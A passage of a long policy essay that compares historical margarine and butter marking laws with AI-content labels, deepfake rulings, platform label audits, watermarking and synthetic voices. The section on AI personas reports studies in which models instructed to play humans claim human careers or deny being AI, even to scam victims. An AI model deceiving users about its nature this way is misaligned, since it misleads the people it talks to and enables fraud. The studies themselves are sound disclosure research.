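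The final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) went further. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But because political videos are not advertisements for goods, he applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He thought California could have confined the law to lies about when and where to vote, or to falsehoods that actually intimidated voters, and could also have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers.

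The Babylon Bee, a satirical site that joined the case, had made the same complaint, arguing that the label made its satire so obvious that there was no point in posting it. The state replied that the law did not cover real parody, since real parody did not pretend to be authentic. Mendez disagreed, because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for authentic ones. The state itself had said earlier that a voter might have believed the Harris video.

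That finding helped the plaintiffs, but it is also the best argument for some kind of label. A viewer who takes a parody for a genuine campaign advertisement has been misled, whatever its maker intended. Kohls had put the word "PARODY" in his title, but a title is a wrapper label, and someone who reposts the video can leave it off. The ruling protects the satirist's timing, but some viewers may miss the joke and be misled. Mendez accepted this in politics because he thought it more dangerous to let the government decide what is true.

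California also offered to drop the size rule and keep the rest of the label, but Mendez refused. Without the wider ban, the law would have required labels on satire but not on fakes made to deceive voters, which are more harmful. He rejected the spoken disclosure for a similar reason, since it applied only to candidates who faked themselves. He objected that these remaining rules singled out particular speakers, so a rule that covered all realistic fakes would avoid that objection. It would still have to pass strict scrutiny when applied to political videos.

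The order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. But Mendez also found the law invalid on its face, so an attempt to enforce it against anyone else would probably fail.

California appealed on 19 September 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers. The account lists no decision and describes the arguments filed in 2026 as concerning a companion law, AB 2655. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* explains that AB 2655 required platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as inauthentic, fake or false. Mendez struck that law down because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. The appeals court could therefore decide the case without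 addressing labels.

### India's tenth of the picture

India's draft rules of October 2025 set a minimum size for AI labels. According to *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, a label had to cover at least 10% of the area of a synthetic picture or video, and a disclaimer had to play during the first 10% of an audio recording. On a picture, the label could be a strip across the full width and a tenth of the height. For an hour-long podcast, the first 10% is six minutes. For a ten-second clip it is one second, which is barely enough time to speak a disclaimer.

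The government dropped the figure from the final rules, issued on 10 February 2026 (DSCI, *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026*, 2026). People must now label synthetic content "clearly and prominently". MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* paraphrases an unnamed senior official as saying that technology companies had complained that they would lose space for the content, making it less appealing to viewers.

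This was a commercial complaint, much like a margarine maker's, and it succeeded without a court case. Its success doesn't show that a 10% label would have driven viewers away, since nobody seems to have published a test of that and the companies had an obvious interest in a smaller label. The final wording at least suits a long podcast and a short clip equally well. But an inspector could measure a tenth of a picture more easily than settle what "prominently" means. The platforms will probably choose small labels unless the government objects.

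### A bot disclosure, a watermark and a full-screen label

A one-line bot disclosure in a commercial chatbot, such as "You are talking to an AI system", would very likely be upheld under all these rulings. Like the notice in *Zauderer*, it is short, factual and about the company's own service. It leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged, and it does not make the chatbot unusable in the way that pink dye made margarine unsaleable. A reminder every three hours adds little to the burden. But the company could reasonably object to wording such as "You are talking to an imitation person", even though it might be accurate in a sense, just as the chocolate makers objected to "substitute".

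A disclosure requirement is less likely to survive a constitutional challenge when nobody is selling anything. California's SB 1001 also covers bots that people use to influence votes, and a court that followed *Kohls* might apply strict scrutiny to that provision. SB 1001's narrow test of intent gives it one advantage over AB 2839, but that may not be enough, because Mendez held that intending to deceive and manipulate voters does not by itself remove constitutional protection from a falsehood.

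A hidden watermark looks safer still under these precedents. Viewers don't notice it, so it can't drown out a message or spoil a joke, and it should hardly affect sales. Like the pink dye, it is something foreign that the law makes a manufacturer add to the product. But the Court's main objection in *Collins* was that the dye would stop people from buying the product.

None of these cases settles whether a signal that only software can read counts as compelled speech. If it does, California would point out that the duty falls on the provider of the AI system, not on the person who posts the video. An anonymous political satirist might still dislike having a date and a unique identifier in every file, even though California does not require the user's name.

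A court would almost certainly strike down a requirement for a label that fills the screen. *Kohls* involved such a label on political videos, and the requirement would fail even if the video were treated as commercial speech. Mendez cited a 2019 appeals ruling against San Francisco, which had required a health warning to cover 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks. The judges found that size unjustified or unduly burdensome, and said that an undue burden is enough to invalidate a disclosure requirement even if the disclosure is accurate and uncontroversial. A European court could reach the same result by the reasoning in *Rau*, since a smaller label would give viewers the same information.

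India's abandoned 10% label would have been half the size of the warning that San Francisco failed to defend, but a court could still strike down a label of that size. The judges in the San Francisco case weighed a particular warning against a particular burden and did not set a maximum for every label. A small icon in the corner of a synthetic advertisement is much easier to defend. On an unpaid political video, though, an American state would have to justify even the icon under strict scrutiny. The most encouragement that the *Kohls* rulings offer is Mendez's remark in 2024 that a well-drafted label might pass.

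## Does the mark reach the final user?

American margarine left the factory in stamped tubs, but grocers rewrapped it in plain paper and restaurants served it unwrapped, so many people who ate it never saw the stamp. AI-made pictures and videos also pass through several hands, and since 2025 journalists and researchers have tested how often the marks on them survive.

### The stamp on the tub

T. L. McAlpine's *Oleomargarine and Butterine*, an 1886 pamphlet against the margarine trade, quotes New York's dairy commissioner as saying that manufacturers and wholesalers generally sold margarine as an imitation, though they knew that retailers would sell it as butter. By his account, the stamp informed wholesalers and retailers but not consumers. The commissioner was campaigning against the trade and had reason to portray it as dishonest, but the Senate agriculture committee described the federal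 stamp in much the same way in 1901.

Manufacturers also made the stamp less clear before the tub left the factory. According to the pamphlet, they stamped "oleomargarine" in tiny letters where few people would look when the law first required the product's name on each package. A later law required Roman letters at least an inch high, and margarine became unpopular for a time. The manufacturers then renamed it "butterine" and printed "butter" in large letters and "ine" in small ones.

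The New York Retail Grocers' Union in effect asked for a built-in mark when it urged its members to stop selling imitation butter until manufacturers offered a version "distinct in appearance and different in color" from real butter. It complained that the existing product constantly tempted dealers to cheat and made customers wary of all butter.

### Colouring margarine at home

After 1902, each pound of white margarine came with a capsule of dye that households mixed in themselves. Lane (2022), in *Stomping the Margarine*, collects memories of this new chore. Working the dye through the softened fat with a spatula or a "butter stomper" took about ten minutes, and some children begged to do it. A 1948 advertisement for Parkay margarine promised to cut the time to 90 seconds with a transparent "Color-Kwik" bag.

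Buyers who had to knead dye into white margarine knew it wasn't butter. But the dye removed the white colour that identified it, so a guest who found yellow margarine in the butter dish had no sign of what it was. A boarding-house cook could also mix in the dye out of the lodgers' sight.

### The rules of 1950

When Congress repealed the margarine taxes in 1950, it instead regulated how shops sold margarine and how restaurants served it. Shops could sell yellow margarine only in packages of a pound or less, under rules settled by House and Senate negotiators in a conference report published by the Senate Committee on Finance. The negotiators wanted to end retail sales from bulk containers, the stage at which customers had stopped seeing the stamp.

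Each package needed a full list of ingredients and the word "margarine" or "oleomargarine" in letters at least as large as any others on the label. That would have ruled out the "butterine" trick. Each piece inside also needed its own wrapper with the word in 20-point type, with capitals roughly a fifth of an inch high. These letters were smaller than those on New Hampshire's tubs, but they stayed on the piece in the customer's refrigerator after the carton was thrown away.

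The Senate had wanted manufacturers to make every piece in a retail package triangular. The negotiators replaced this with the inner wrapper, but they kept the triangle as an option for restaurants, where diners don't normally see a wrapper. A restaurant had to display a prominent notice that it served margarine, or say so on the menu in type no smaller than it normally used for other food. It also had to label each serving or make it triangular, so that diners could tell which pat was margarine. The rule applied even if the restaurant gave the margarine away, and it is still in the U.S. Code.

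Unlike pink dye, a triangular shape did not change the margarine's colour or taste, but some people still found it silly. Time reported that a congressman suggested Florida growers should perhaps have to sell their artificially coloured oranges in a square shape.

Congress gave a commercial reason for regulating margarine served in restaurants. In *21 U.S.C. § 347a* (1950), it declared that unidentified yellow margarine depressed the market for both butter and clearly identified margarine. It said this was true whether or not the margarine had crossed a state line, presumably so that the federal rule could cover a café supplied by a local factory.

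The triangle helped diners only where restaurants obeyed the rule. According to records of the FDA, the federal food regulator, the Green Parrot Cafe in Coweta, Oklahoma, served yellow margarine in January 1955 without a notice, a label or the triangular shape. It received a $50 fine nine months later. A customer who had learned to look for triangles would have had more reason to mistake that margarine for butter.

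### How often do platforms label AI content?

A social media platform is usually the closest equivalent to the shop counter for a synthetic picture. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found that nine platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest, claimed to look for marks attached to content when it was made.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested those five platforms by publishing 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos over three weeks. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

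For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Results depended on the generator, the platform and even the device the tester uploaded from.

The newest test came after Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten popular generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September they uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

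| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the testers used different generators and the September samples were tiny. But Instagram's rise is too large to be due to chance in sampling. The platforms can evidently do much better when they try, though in September a missing label still didn't mean that a video was real.

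### Missing, stripped and ignored marks

Some files never receive a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38%. In October 2025, a developer version of OpenAI's video generator Sora added neither a visible watermark nor provenance metadata, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Marking had improved by September 2026, at least among popular tools. Fifteen of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made carried a machine-readable mark, even though older generators still had until December to comply with the EU rule.

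Other files lose their marks on the way to the user. The Post uploaded one Sora video with its metadata intact to eight platforms, and all eight stripped the metadata. A tester for Indicator found that cropping an AI-made video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, also removed the metadata that many platforms rely on.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect had survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. On other platforms, a person who downloads a labelled clip and reposts it elsewhere may leave the label behind, just as the grocer's customer left the stamp behind on the tub.

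Platforms also miss marks that are present, which is how IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained many of the failures in Indicator's March audit. Meta's generator recorded the use of AI in one metadata format, while Google's and OpenAI's used another, Content Credentials. Instagram read only the first format and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complicated version of Content Credentials that Google used.

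This was the main problem in the September test. The platforms left 23 uploads unlabelled, and 18 of those had a machine-readable mark when the researchers uploaded them. The other five came from Luma, the only generator that added no such mark. Incompatible formats may not explain every case. An Adobe director who works on Content Credentials told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it internally without showing it to users.

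Even a platform that reads the mark and adds a label may put the label where few people look. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the Post's video, and it placed the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. In a larger sample of posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible.

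The three failures need different remedies. Article 50 makes the generator's provider responsible for missing marks, but it does not require platforms to read or preserve marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure they might take. That is weaker than the 1950 act, which made the restaurant itself responsible for the serving. California's platform rules, which start in January 2027, come closer because they bind the platform itself.

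### Unmarked content and open models

The upload tests measured an easy case, because the testers used well-known generators, did nothing to hide the marks and posted the files promptly. Rijsbosch and colleagues sampled 500 public posts by other people and judged by eye which were deepfakes. They found 43 among posts on subjects such as floods, war and Donald Trump, and the platforms had labelled only 14 of them (33%). They could easily have missed the most convincing fakes, so the true rate may be lower. The sample was too small to give a rate for any whole platform, but the deepfakes in it had a median of 160,000 views.

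Some of the unlabelled posts may have come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If separate software adds the mark after the model has made a picture, a user who runs the model at home can leave that software out. This resembles the dye capsule, because in both cases the last stage of production happens at home, where inspectors don't go. But people who coloured margarine at home usually ate it themselves, whereas the audience for a deepfake had no part in making it.

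A platform can try to recognise unmarked AI content from the picture itself. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing automatic detection and tagging of posts. Detection doesn't depend on the generator's cooperation, but it can mistake a real photograph for a synthetic one. YouTube lets creators remove labels added by its system, which protects honest photographers but also lets forgers easily remove correct labels. When *Governance of AI-Generated Content* reviewed the platforms' policies, only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose human-made work had been labelled as AI.

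### Asking an AI persona what it is

An AI persona has no file from which a label can be removed, but a company that builds a service on somebody else's model can leave out the on-screen notice, and a phone call has no screen. Users can still ask whether they are talking to an AI, and several recent studies have tested whether the persona answers truthfully.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) audited sixteen open-weight models. He instructed each one to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, then asked four questions about its expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge. For comparison, he asked the models the same questions with no instructions, or with instructions to be an AI assistant. He collected 19,200 answers and used another model to judge whether each answer acknowledged, directly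 or indirectly, that it came from an AI.

Without a professional role, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With one, they did so in only 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the first question, only 3.8% of the neurosurgeon persona's replies mentioned AI, and some described medical school and a surgical residency. Larger models did not reliably disclose this more often than small ones.

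Diep didn't ask "Are you an AI?", and his instructions gave the models a human career, so a low disclosure rate is not surprising. When he added a sentence telling the neurosurgeon persona to be truthful if anyone asked what it really was, it disclosed in 66.6% of answers, up from 22.7%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models could keep the role and still disclose that they were AI, but most did so reliably only when the operator specifically allowed it, and a few didn't even then.

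*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six text models would disclose that they were AI when asked directly, using twenty phrasings of the question. Most models disclosed nearly every time when they were told only to be a helpful assistant. An instruction as ordinary as "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old" cut the rate to below 50% in most of them. When the researchers also told the models never to say they were AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

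*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models that had been instructed to keep up a human persona. The researchers asked each model five blunt questions, including "Are you a bot?", twenty times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. Scam victims are probably the people who most need an honest answer, and in this test a scammer could prevent one with an ordinary instruction.

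These studies used questions that researchers had written. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries. Participants read or heard part of a conversation and said what they would ask to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of their responses asked this directly. Others asked "Are you married?" or suggested a video call, and 37% did not really probe at all. People were less direct in dating scenarios, perhaps because the question could offend a real person.

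The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models. Disclosure ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so developers can apparently improve this behaviour greatly. But the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. The instruction "Never say you are AI" cut disclosure to between 3% and 27% in the models that had done best.

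Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the results still count against Utah's general rule of disclosure on request. If 31% of people ask directly and the model answers truthfully 92% of the time, about 29% of all people learn the truth that way. Some of the others might learn it by asking indirectly, but the law does not guarantee that.

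### What would a triangular serving look like for AI?

A diner can recognise margarine by its triangular pat without having to ask, until somebody spreads it. For video, the closest equivalent is an icon inside the frames, which the EU code already requires where possible. Visible marks of this kind can survive copying, but they are often too easy to miss. Rijsbosch and colleagues found some visible sign of AI inside 31 of the 141 posts that they judged to be AI-made or computer-rendered. In 14 of those 31, the only sign was a small symbol for Gemini, Google's AI, in the bottom right-hand corner.

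Written conversation is harder to mark because anyone can copy the words without the label. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer truthfully whenever a user directly asks whether they are AI, whatever role the operator has assigned. A companion chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?" They rejected a universal safe phrase that would always trigger disclosure, because many people would not know it and attackers would know which phrase to suppress. Their proposal still allows role-play, and an operator would find it harder to remove than a notice on a website. But it helps only people who think to ask, as a truthful waiter does, whereas serving margarine in triangular pats marked it even for diners who didn't ask.

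For speech, a synthetic-sounding voice is a better candidate for a mark that reaches the final user. In a remark posted by Willison (2018), the writer Stewart Brand argued that the voice of a synthetic intelligence "should sound synthetic". *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) makes this idea specific by proposing that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, a device sound engineers used in the mid-twentieth century to make actors sound like robots.

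A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady tone, which replaces each frequency in the voice with two others, the sum and the difference of that frequency and the tone's. The overtones of a natural voice fall at whole-number multiples of its pitch, such as 200, 400 and 600 hertz (cycles per second). A 60-hertz tone moves these to 140, 260, 340, 460, 540 and 660 hertz. Listeners hear the result as metallic, though at a suitable setting they can still follow the words.

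Schneier and Raghavan argue that a label is not enough for speech, because AI voices will turn up in many forms. Their mark, a modulator applied to the AI's voice, would work in any language and on a clip only a second long. A spoken disclaimer at the start of a call is less reliable, because a caller may miss it and anyone can edit it out of a recording. The modulator also doesn't limit what the AI can say or how well it can say it.

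A scammer would leave out the modulator that makes AI voices sound robotic. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI voices should sound robotic again* (2025) includes a prediction that most uses will run through popular voice services from major companies, and these companies could apply the effect for all their customers. That would cover most call centres, but not a scammer with an open-weight voice model, whose natural-sounding fakes might then seem more genuine.

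The modulator could identify a voice without spoiling it, like the triangle, or make it unappealing, like the pink dye, depending on what people want the voice for. A customer who calls a bank to check a balance loses little if the voice sounds metallic. An audiobook or a companion app might lose most of its appeal, and a person who speaks through a synthesiser because of a disability would have to sound like a robot in every conversation. A law would need to exempt at least that person. It could begin with automated business calls, where the person who answers has no screen to show a notice and may not have expected a machine to call.

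## Can a hidden tracer or a mark of origin do what a label cannot?

A wrapper label doesn't help buyers when a trader mixes margarine into butter and sells the mixture as butter. Deelstra, Thorburn Burns and Walker (2014), in *The adulteration of food, lessons from the past*, write that in Europe such mixing "nearly became established as a regular industry". Belgian food laboratories pooled ten years of results in 1888 and found that about 24% of their butter samples were adulterated, though inspectors had presumably sent in the ones they already suspected. Several governments responded by requiring a hidden tracer in margarine, and Danish and Dutch exporters put a controlled mark of origin on their butter.

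### Testing butter without a tracer

Chemists first tried to tell the fats apart by their natural composition. Butterfat contains butyric acid and other light fatty acids that evaporate with steam, whereas beef fat and lard contain almost none. An analyst broke down five grams of melted fat, distilled off the light acids and measured how many cubic centimetres of alkali neutralised them, a figure called the Reichert–Meissl value. *Edible fats and oils* (Simmons and Mitchell, 1911) reports that the value for pure butter was usually between 20 and 33.

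That range was too wide to catch much careful fraud. A trader who started with butter near the top of it could add 10% or more of another fat and still pass. An honest farmer could also fail without adding anything. Britain condemned large quantities of Dutch butter for low values until an investigator, van Rijn, traced the problem to cows left out too late in the autumn. The value for butter from one herd of seven fell from 24.4 in September to 19.0 in late October, then rose to 25.4 by December after the cows moved indoors.

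In 1900 Belgium banned the sale of "abnormal" butter, or butter with unusual chemical values, even if no one could prove it was adulterated. The chemist Jules Wauters called the law unjust because some normal cows produced such butter. In a Ghent case, judges acquitted the alleged counterfeiters after a professor told them that science could not declare the butter adulterated. Actual counterfeiters learned to use margarine made with coconut oil, whose light acids helped their mixtures reach the official values.

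Software that checks whether an unmarked picture looks AI-made relies on the same principle and has the same weakness, since genuine pictures vary and imitations improve. In *SynthID-Image*, a paper on Google DeepMind's image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call such detectors generally less reliable than deliberately placed marks. They add that a detector may identify a picture as synthetic without establishing where it came from.

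In March 1897 the Belgian chemist Léon Crismer told his colleagues that they could not prove butter contained margarine if margarine made up less than 35% of the mixture. He thought this would remain true until somebody found a substance in margarine that was easy to detect and hard to remove.

### Sesame oil in the margarine

Germany chose such a substance three months later. Its law of 15 June 1897 required margarine manufacturers to include at least ten parts of sesame oil in every hundred parts of the fats and oils they used. Sesame oil is edible and contains sesamol, which reacts with strong hydrochloric acid and furfural to produce a red colour. Simmons and Mitchell describe margarine made this way as having a "latent colour".

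*Die Untersuchung landwirtschaftlich und gewerblich wichtiger Stoffe* (König, 1906), a German handbook of chemical analysis, reprints the official instructions of April 1898. The analyst added 0.1 cm³ of furfural solution and 10 cm³ of strong acid to 6 cm³ of melted butterfat, then shook the mixture hard for at least half a minute. If the acid that settled to the bottom was distinctly red and the colour did not soon disappear, the butter contained sesame oil, so somebody had almost certainly added margarine.

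An older version of the test, which used cane sugar instead of furfural, could detect sesame oil at about 2% of a sample. German margarine contained 10% sesame oil, so an inspector could detect margarine once it made up about a fifth of the butter. By 1905 chemists could detect 0.1% sesame oil with a more laborious version, equivalent to about 1% margarine and far below Crismer's 35%.

Austria also made sesame oil compulsory, and Belgium followed in October 1900, but the Belgian decree required only 5%. With half as much tracer, the older test would have detected margarine only once it made up about 40% of the mixture, which was no better than having no tracer. Wauters's more sensitive version lowered that threshold to below 20%. Belgium also required 0.5% potato flour, which could be detected with iodine, giving inspectors a second signal if the first was unclear. The EU's code on AI-made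 content calls for two techniques for much the same reason.

A tracer also has to be harmless. A Belgian commission considered phenolphthalein, which is easy to detect because it turns pink in alkali. It is also a laxative, and the commission rejected it by seven votes to three, with three abstentions.

### Missed margarine and false alarms

The sesame test's main weakness was that it could detect only margarine whose manufacturer had added the oil. Wauters warned in 1898 that without international agreement on the tracer, fraudsters could go on mixing untraced margarine into butter. Dutch manufacturers resisted any tracer, and Dutch delegates were still opposing sesame oil at an international dairy congress in 1907. Deelstra and colleagues do not say how many frauds the test exposed.

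Belgian inspectors at the Dutch border tested butter by its Reichert–Meissl value instead, presumably because they could not count on finding sesame oil. In 1904, 60% of the imported butter had values below 25, while butter taken directly from production sites averaged between 30 and 32. The gap suggests widespread fraud, although late grazing could explain some of it. Courts still acquitted most of the accused importers, because Dutch chemists testified for them and nobody could say for certain how low the value for pure butter could fall.

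The best-documented false alarms came from synthetic butter dyes, some of which turned red in the acid even when there was no sesame oil. Before running the test, German analysts therefore had to wash the fat with weaker acid until no more red came out. *Fatty Foods*, a British handbook for analysts, recommended testing a second sample without furfural. If sesame oil was present, the sample with furfural would turn a deeper colour.

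Farmers fed their cows the cake left over from pressing sesame seeds, so genuine butter might also have given the colour. To check, the British Board of Agriculture fed cows the cake for several weeks, and their butter did not give it.

Cottonseed oil, which British manufacturers used for their own reasons, was a less dependable tracer. About 80% of the margarine sold in Britain contained some, and chemists had a test for it, but butter from cows fed on cottonseed cake could also give a faint positive result. *Fatty Foods* still treated a positive result as proof of adulteration. Simmons and Mitchell did not, which was safer because a farmer could otherwise be convicted over what his cows had eaten.

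### How an invisible watermark works

Google's SynthID-Image had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. After a generator makes a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds the watermark by changing the picture very slightly. A second network, the decoder, can later score a copy of the picture, and it reports a watermark if the score is above a fixed threshold. It works without the original picture or the instructions that produced it.

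Engineers train the two networks together. They take an image *x*, let the encoder produce a marked version *f(x)*, and apply some random everyday alteration *t*, such as resizing, cropping or compression. The decoder then has to tell marked images from unmarked ones. Over many images, training adjusts both networks to

*minimise the average of [decoder's error on t(f(x)) + decoder's error on t(x)], while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*

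Here *d* measures how different two pictures look to a person, and *ε* is the largest difference the engineers will accept. A larger *ε* allows a watermark that is easier to detect but also easier to see. Adding sesame oil to margarine involved a similar compromise, since a smaller dose altered the margarine less but was harder to detect.

No formula measures a mark's visibility well, so Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on people. Team members compared marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team wanted them to be right about half the time, as if guessing. Outside raters saw only one version of each picture and looked for flaws, which is closer to how the public sees pictures.

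A watermark can also carry a short message, such as which model made the picture. Longer messages are harder to hide and to recover. Logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs are difficult to mark without visible damage. A company can make its watermark work better overall by leaving some of these images unmarked, but then nobody can detect those images by looking for a watermark.

The engineers still have to set the threshold. They run the decoder on a large collection of unmarked images and choose a score that only a small share of them exceed (0.1% in Google's published comparison). They therefore have some choice over the false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold flags fewer real photographs but misses more watermarks.

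Gowal and colleagues think earlier studies overstated how durable watermarks are, because those studies set a different detection threshold for each kind of alteration, while a working detector has to use one threshold for everything. Their own comparison used a single threshold for each system. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners missed fewer watermarks than its rivals, on average across many alterations, and its watermarks were also the least visible. This is good evidence about ordinary editing, though Google was testing its own product.

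The marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read survived the independent upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. But the researchers did not try to remove the marks, and people who do try can sometimes succeed. The European Commission says its AI Office will review the voluntary code on marking at least every two years, so the recommended techniques can change with the technology.

### What a missing watermark means

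Suppose 30% of the images on a website are AI-made, half of those carry a readable watermark, and the detector mistakenly flags 0.1% of real images. Out of 100,000 images, 30,000 are AI-made, and 15,000 of those carry the watermark. The detector also flags 70 of the 70,000 real images.

The detector therefore flags 15,070 images, of which 15,000 are AI-made, so a flagged image has a 99.5% chance of being AI-made. Of the 84,930 images it does not flag, 15,000 are also AI-made, so an unflagged image still has about an 18% chance of being AI-made. The chance before checking was 30%, so a missing watermark is only mildly reassuring.

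The next table shows how the answers change with the assumptions. The false-alarm rate is 0.1% throughout.

| Share of images that are AI-made | Share of those with a readable mark | Chance that a flagged image is AI-made | Chance that an unflagged image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 99.5% | 18% |
| 30% | 90% | 99.7% | 4% |
| 30% | 10% | 97.7% | 28% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 0.5% |

If 90% of AI-made images are marked, a missing watermark is fairly good evidence that a picture is real, which is a strong argument for wide adoption. But that average may not hold for suspicious pictures, because people who want to deceive avoid marked generators when they can. The third row may describe those pictures better than the first, and in that row a missing watermark is almost no evidence that a picture is real.

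False alarms matter most where AI-made images are rare, as in the last row. On a site where people post almost only their own photographs, about one in six flagged images would be a real photograph. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run decoders on most of the content people share. At this error rate, a company that checked a billion real photographs would wrongly flag a million. It should at least look for other evidence before punishing anyone.

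The calculation also assumes that nobody forges a watermark. Someone who managed to add one to a genuine photograph could make an embarrassing event look invented. A politician caught on camera might gain a great deal from that, whereas a forger had little reason to add sesame oil to somebody else's butter, except perhaps to ruin a competitor.

### The Danish horns

Dairies that sold genuine butter had a reason to keep a mark on it. According to *Our story*, the modern Lurpak brand's own history, the Danish mark, a pair of entwined Bronze Age horns called lurs, became a registered trade mark on 23 October 1901. *Our story* also reports that a 1906 law made it the official symbol of all exported Danish butter. From 1911, only dairies that took part in compulsory tastings could use the mark.

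The Lur mark certified more than nationality. *Danmarks Handel og Industri* (Krenchel, 1919), a handbook prepared for the Danish trade ministry, reprints some of the rules, which required creameries to heat their milk or cream to at least 80°C and keep the water in the butter to 16% or less. Creameries put the mark on the packaging and on paper labels laid directly on the butter, and the agriculture minister could require letters or numbers as well.

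The state also controlled the supply of marks. Nobody could make the printing blocks without the minister's consent, and nobody could sell empty packaging that showed the horns. A creamery that closed had to return its unused materials, and no approved creamery could bring in unmarked butter from outside. With any wrapper label, a fraudster can put somebody else's butter in a genuine wrapper, and these rules dealt with that weakness.

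Government butter inspectors and the police supervised the creameries, which also had to submit butter to surprise exhibitions. As Krenchel explains, a creamery whose butter proved inferior lost the mark and therefore the right to export. This penalty was heavier than the ones most margarine sellers faced, and it was easier to impose because the government only had to withdraw permission. Exporters of foreign butter in sealed tins had to press "Not Danish" into the packaging, in three languages.

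Denmark's agriculture minister owned the trade mark in England, so Denmark had a legal basis for acting against imitators in its main market. *Reputation and export performance* (Higgins and Mordhorst, 2008) argues that the mark and the rigorous prosecution of sellers who passed off other butter as Danish were vital to Danish butter's reputation. Rival countries were by then making butter of comparable quality, so better dairies alone could not guarantee Danish farmers a higher price.

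By 1914, Danish butter had taken a sizeable share of the British market, largely from Irish suppliers. *Competition between organisational forms in Danish and Irish dairying* notes that historians usually credit Denmark's cooperative creameries, and argues that differences between the two countries' private dairies mattered too. Danish creameries also exported year-round, while Irish production was highly seasonal.

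The timing also counts against giving the Lur mark most of the credit. Britain's share of Denmark's agricultural exports by value rose from 49% in the late 1870s to 73% by the start of the twentieth century, when the mark was new or did not yet exist. The mark probably helped Danish dairies keep a price premium they had already earned. Sweden evidently copied the idea, introducing a registered "rune mark" for export butter in 1904. According to the statistical handbook *Sweden*, the rune mark also indicated quality.

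### Dutch butter control

Dutch dairies began from a worse position. Croesen writes in *De geschiedenis van de ontwikkeling van de Nederlandsche zuivelbereiding* (1931) that adulterated butter was a small part of Dutch output but did great harm to the trade abroad. Foreign buyers could not tell which Dutch butter was adulterated, so they distrusted all of it.

Chemical tests offered honest dairies limited protection. *Adulterated Butter*, a London cable that a New Zealand newspaper printed in 1905, reported that traders were shipping colonial butter to Holland, mixing in about 50% of a new adulterant, and selling the mixture in England as Dutch butter. According to the cable, analysts could not detect the adulterant, and the traders made a profit of 30 shillings a hundredweight.

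The dairy industry set up government-supervised butter control stations. Inspectors examined the milk as well as the butter and took samples several times a month. Approved producers could put an official guarantee mark on their butter. This also dealt with the autumn problem, since a farmer whose genuine butter had an unusually low value could point to an inspector who had seen where it came from.

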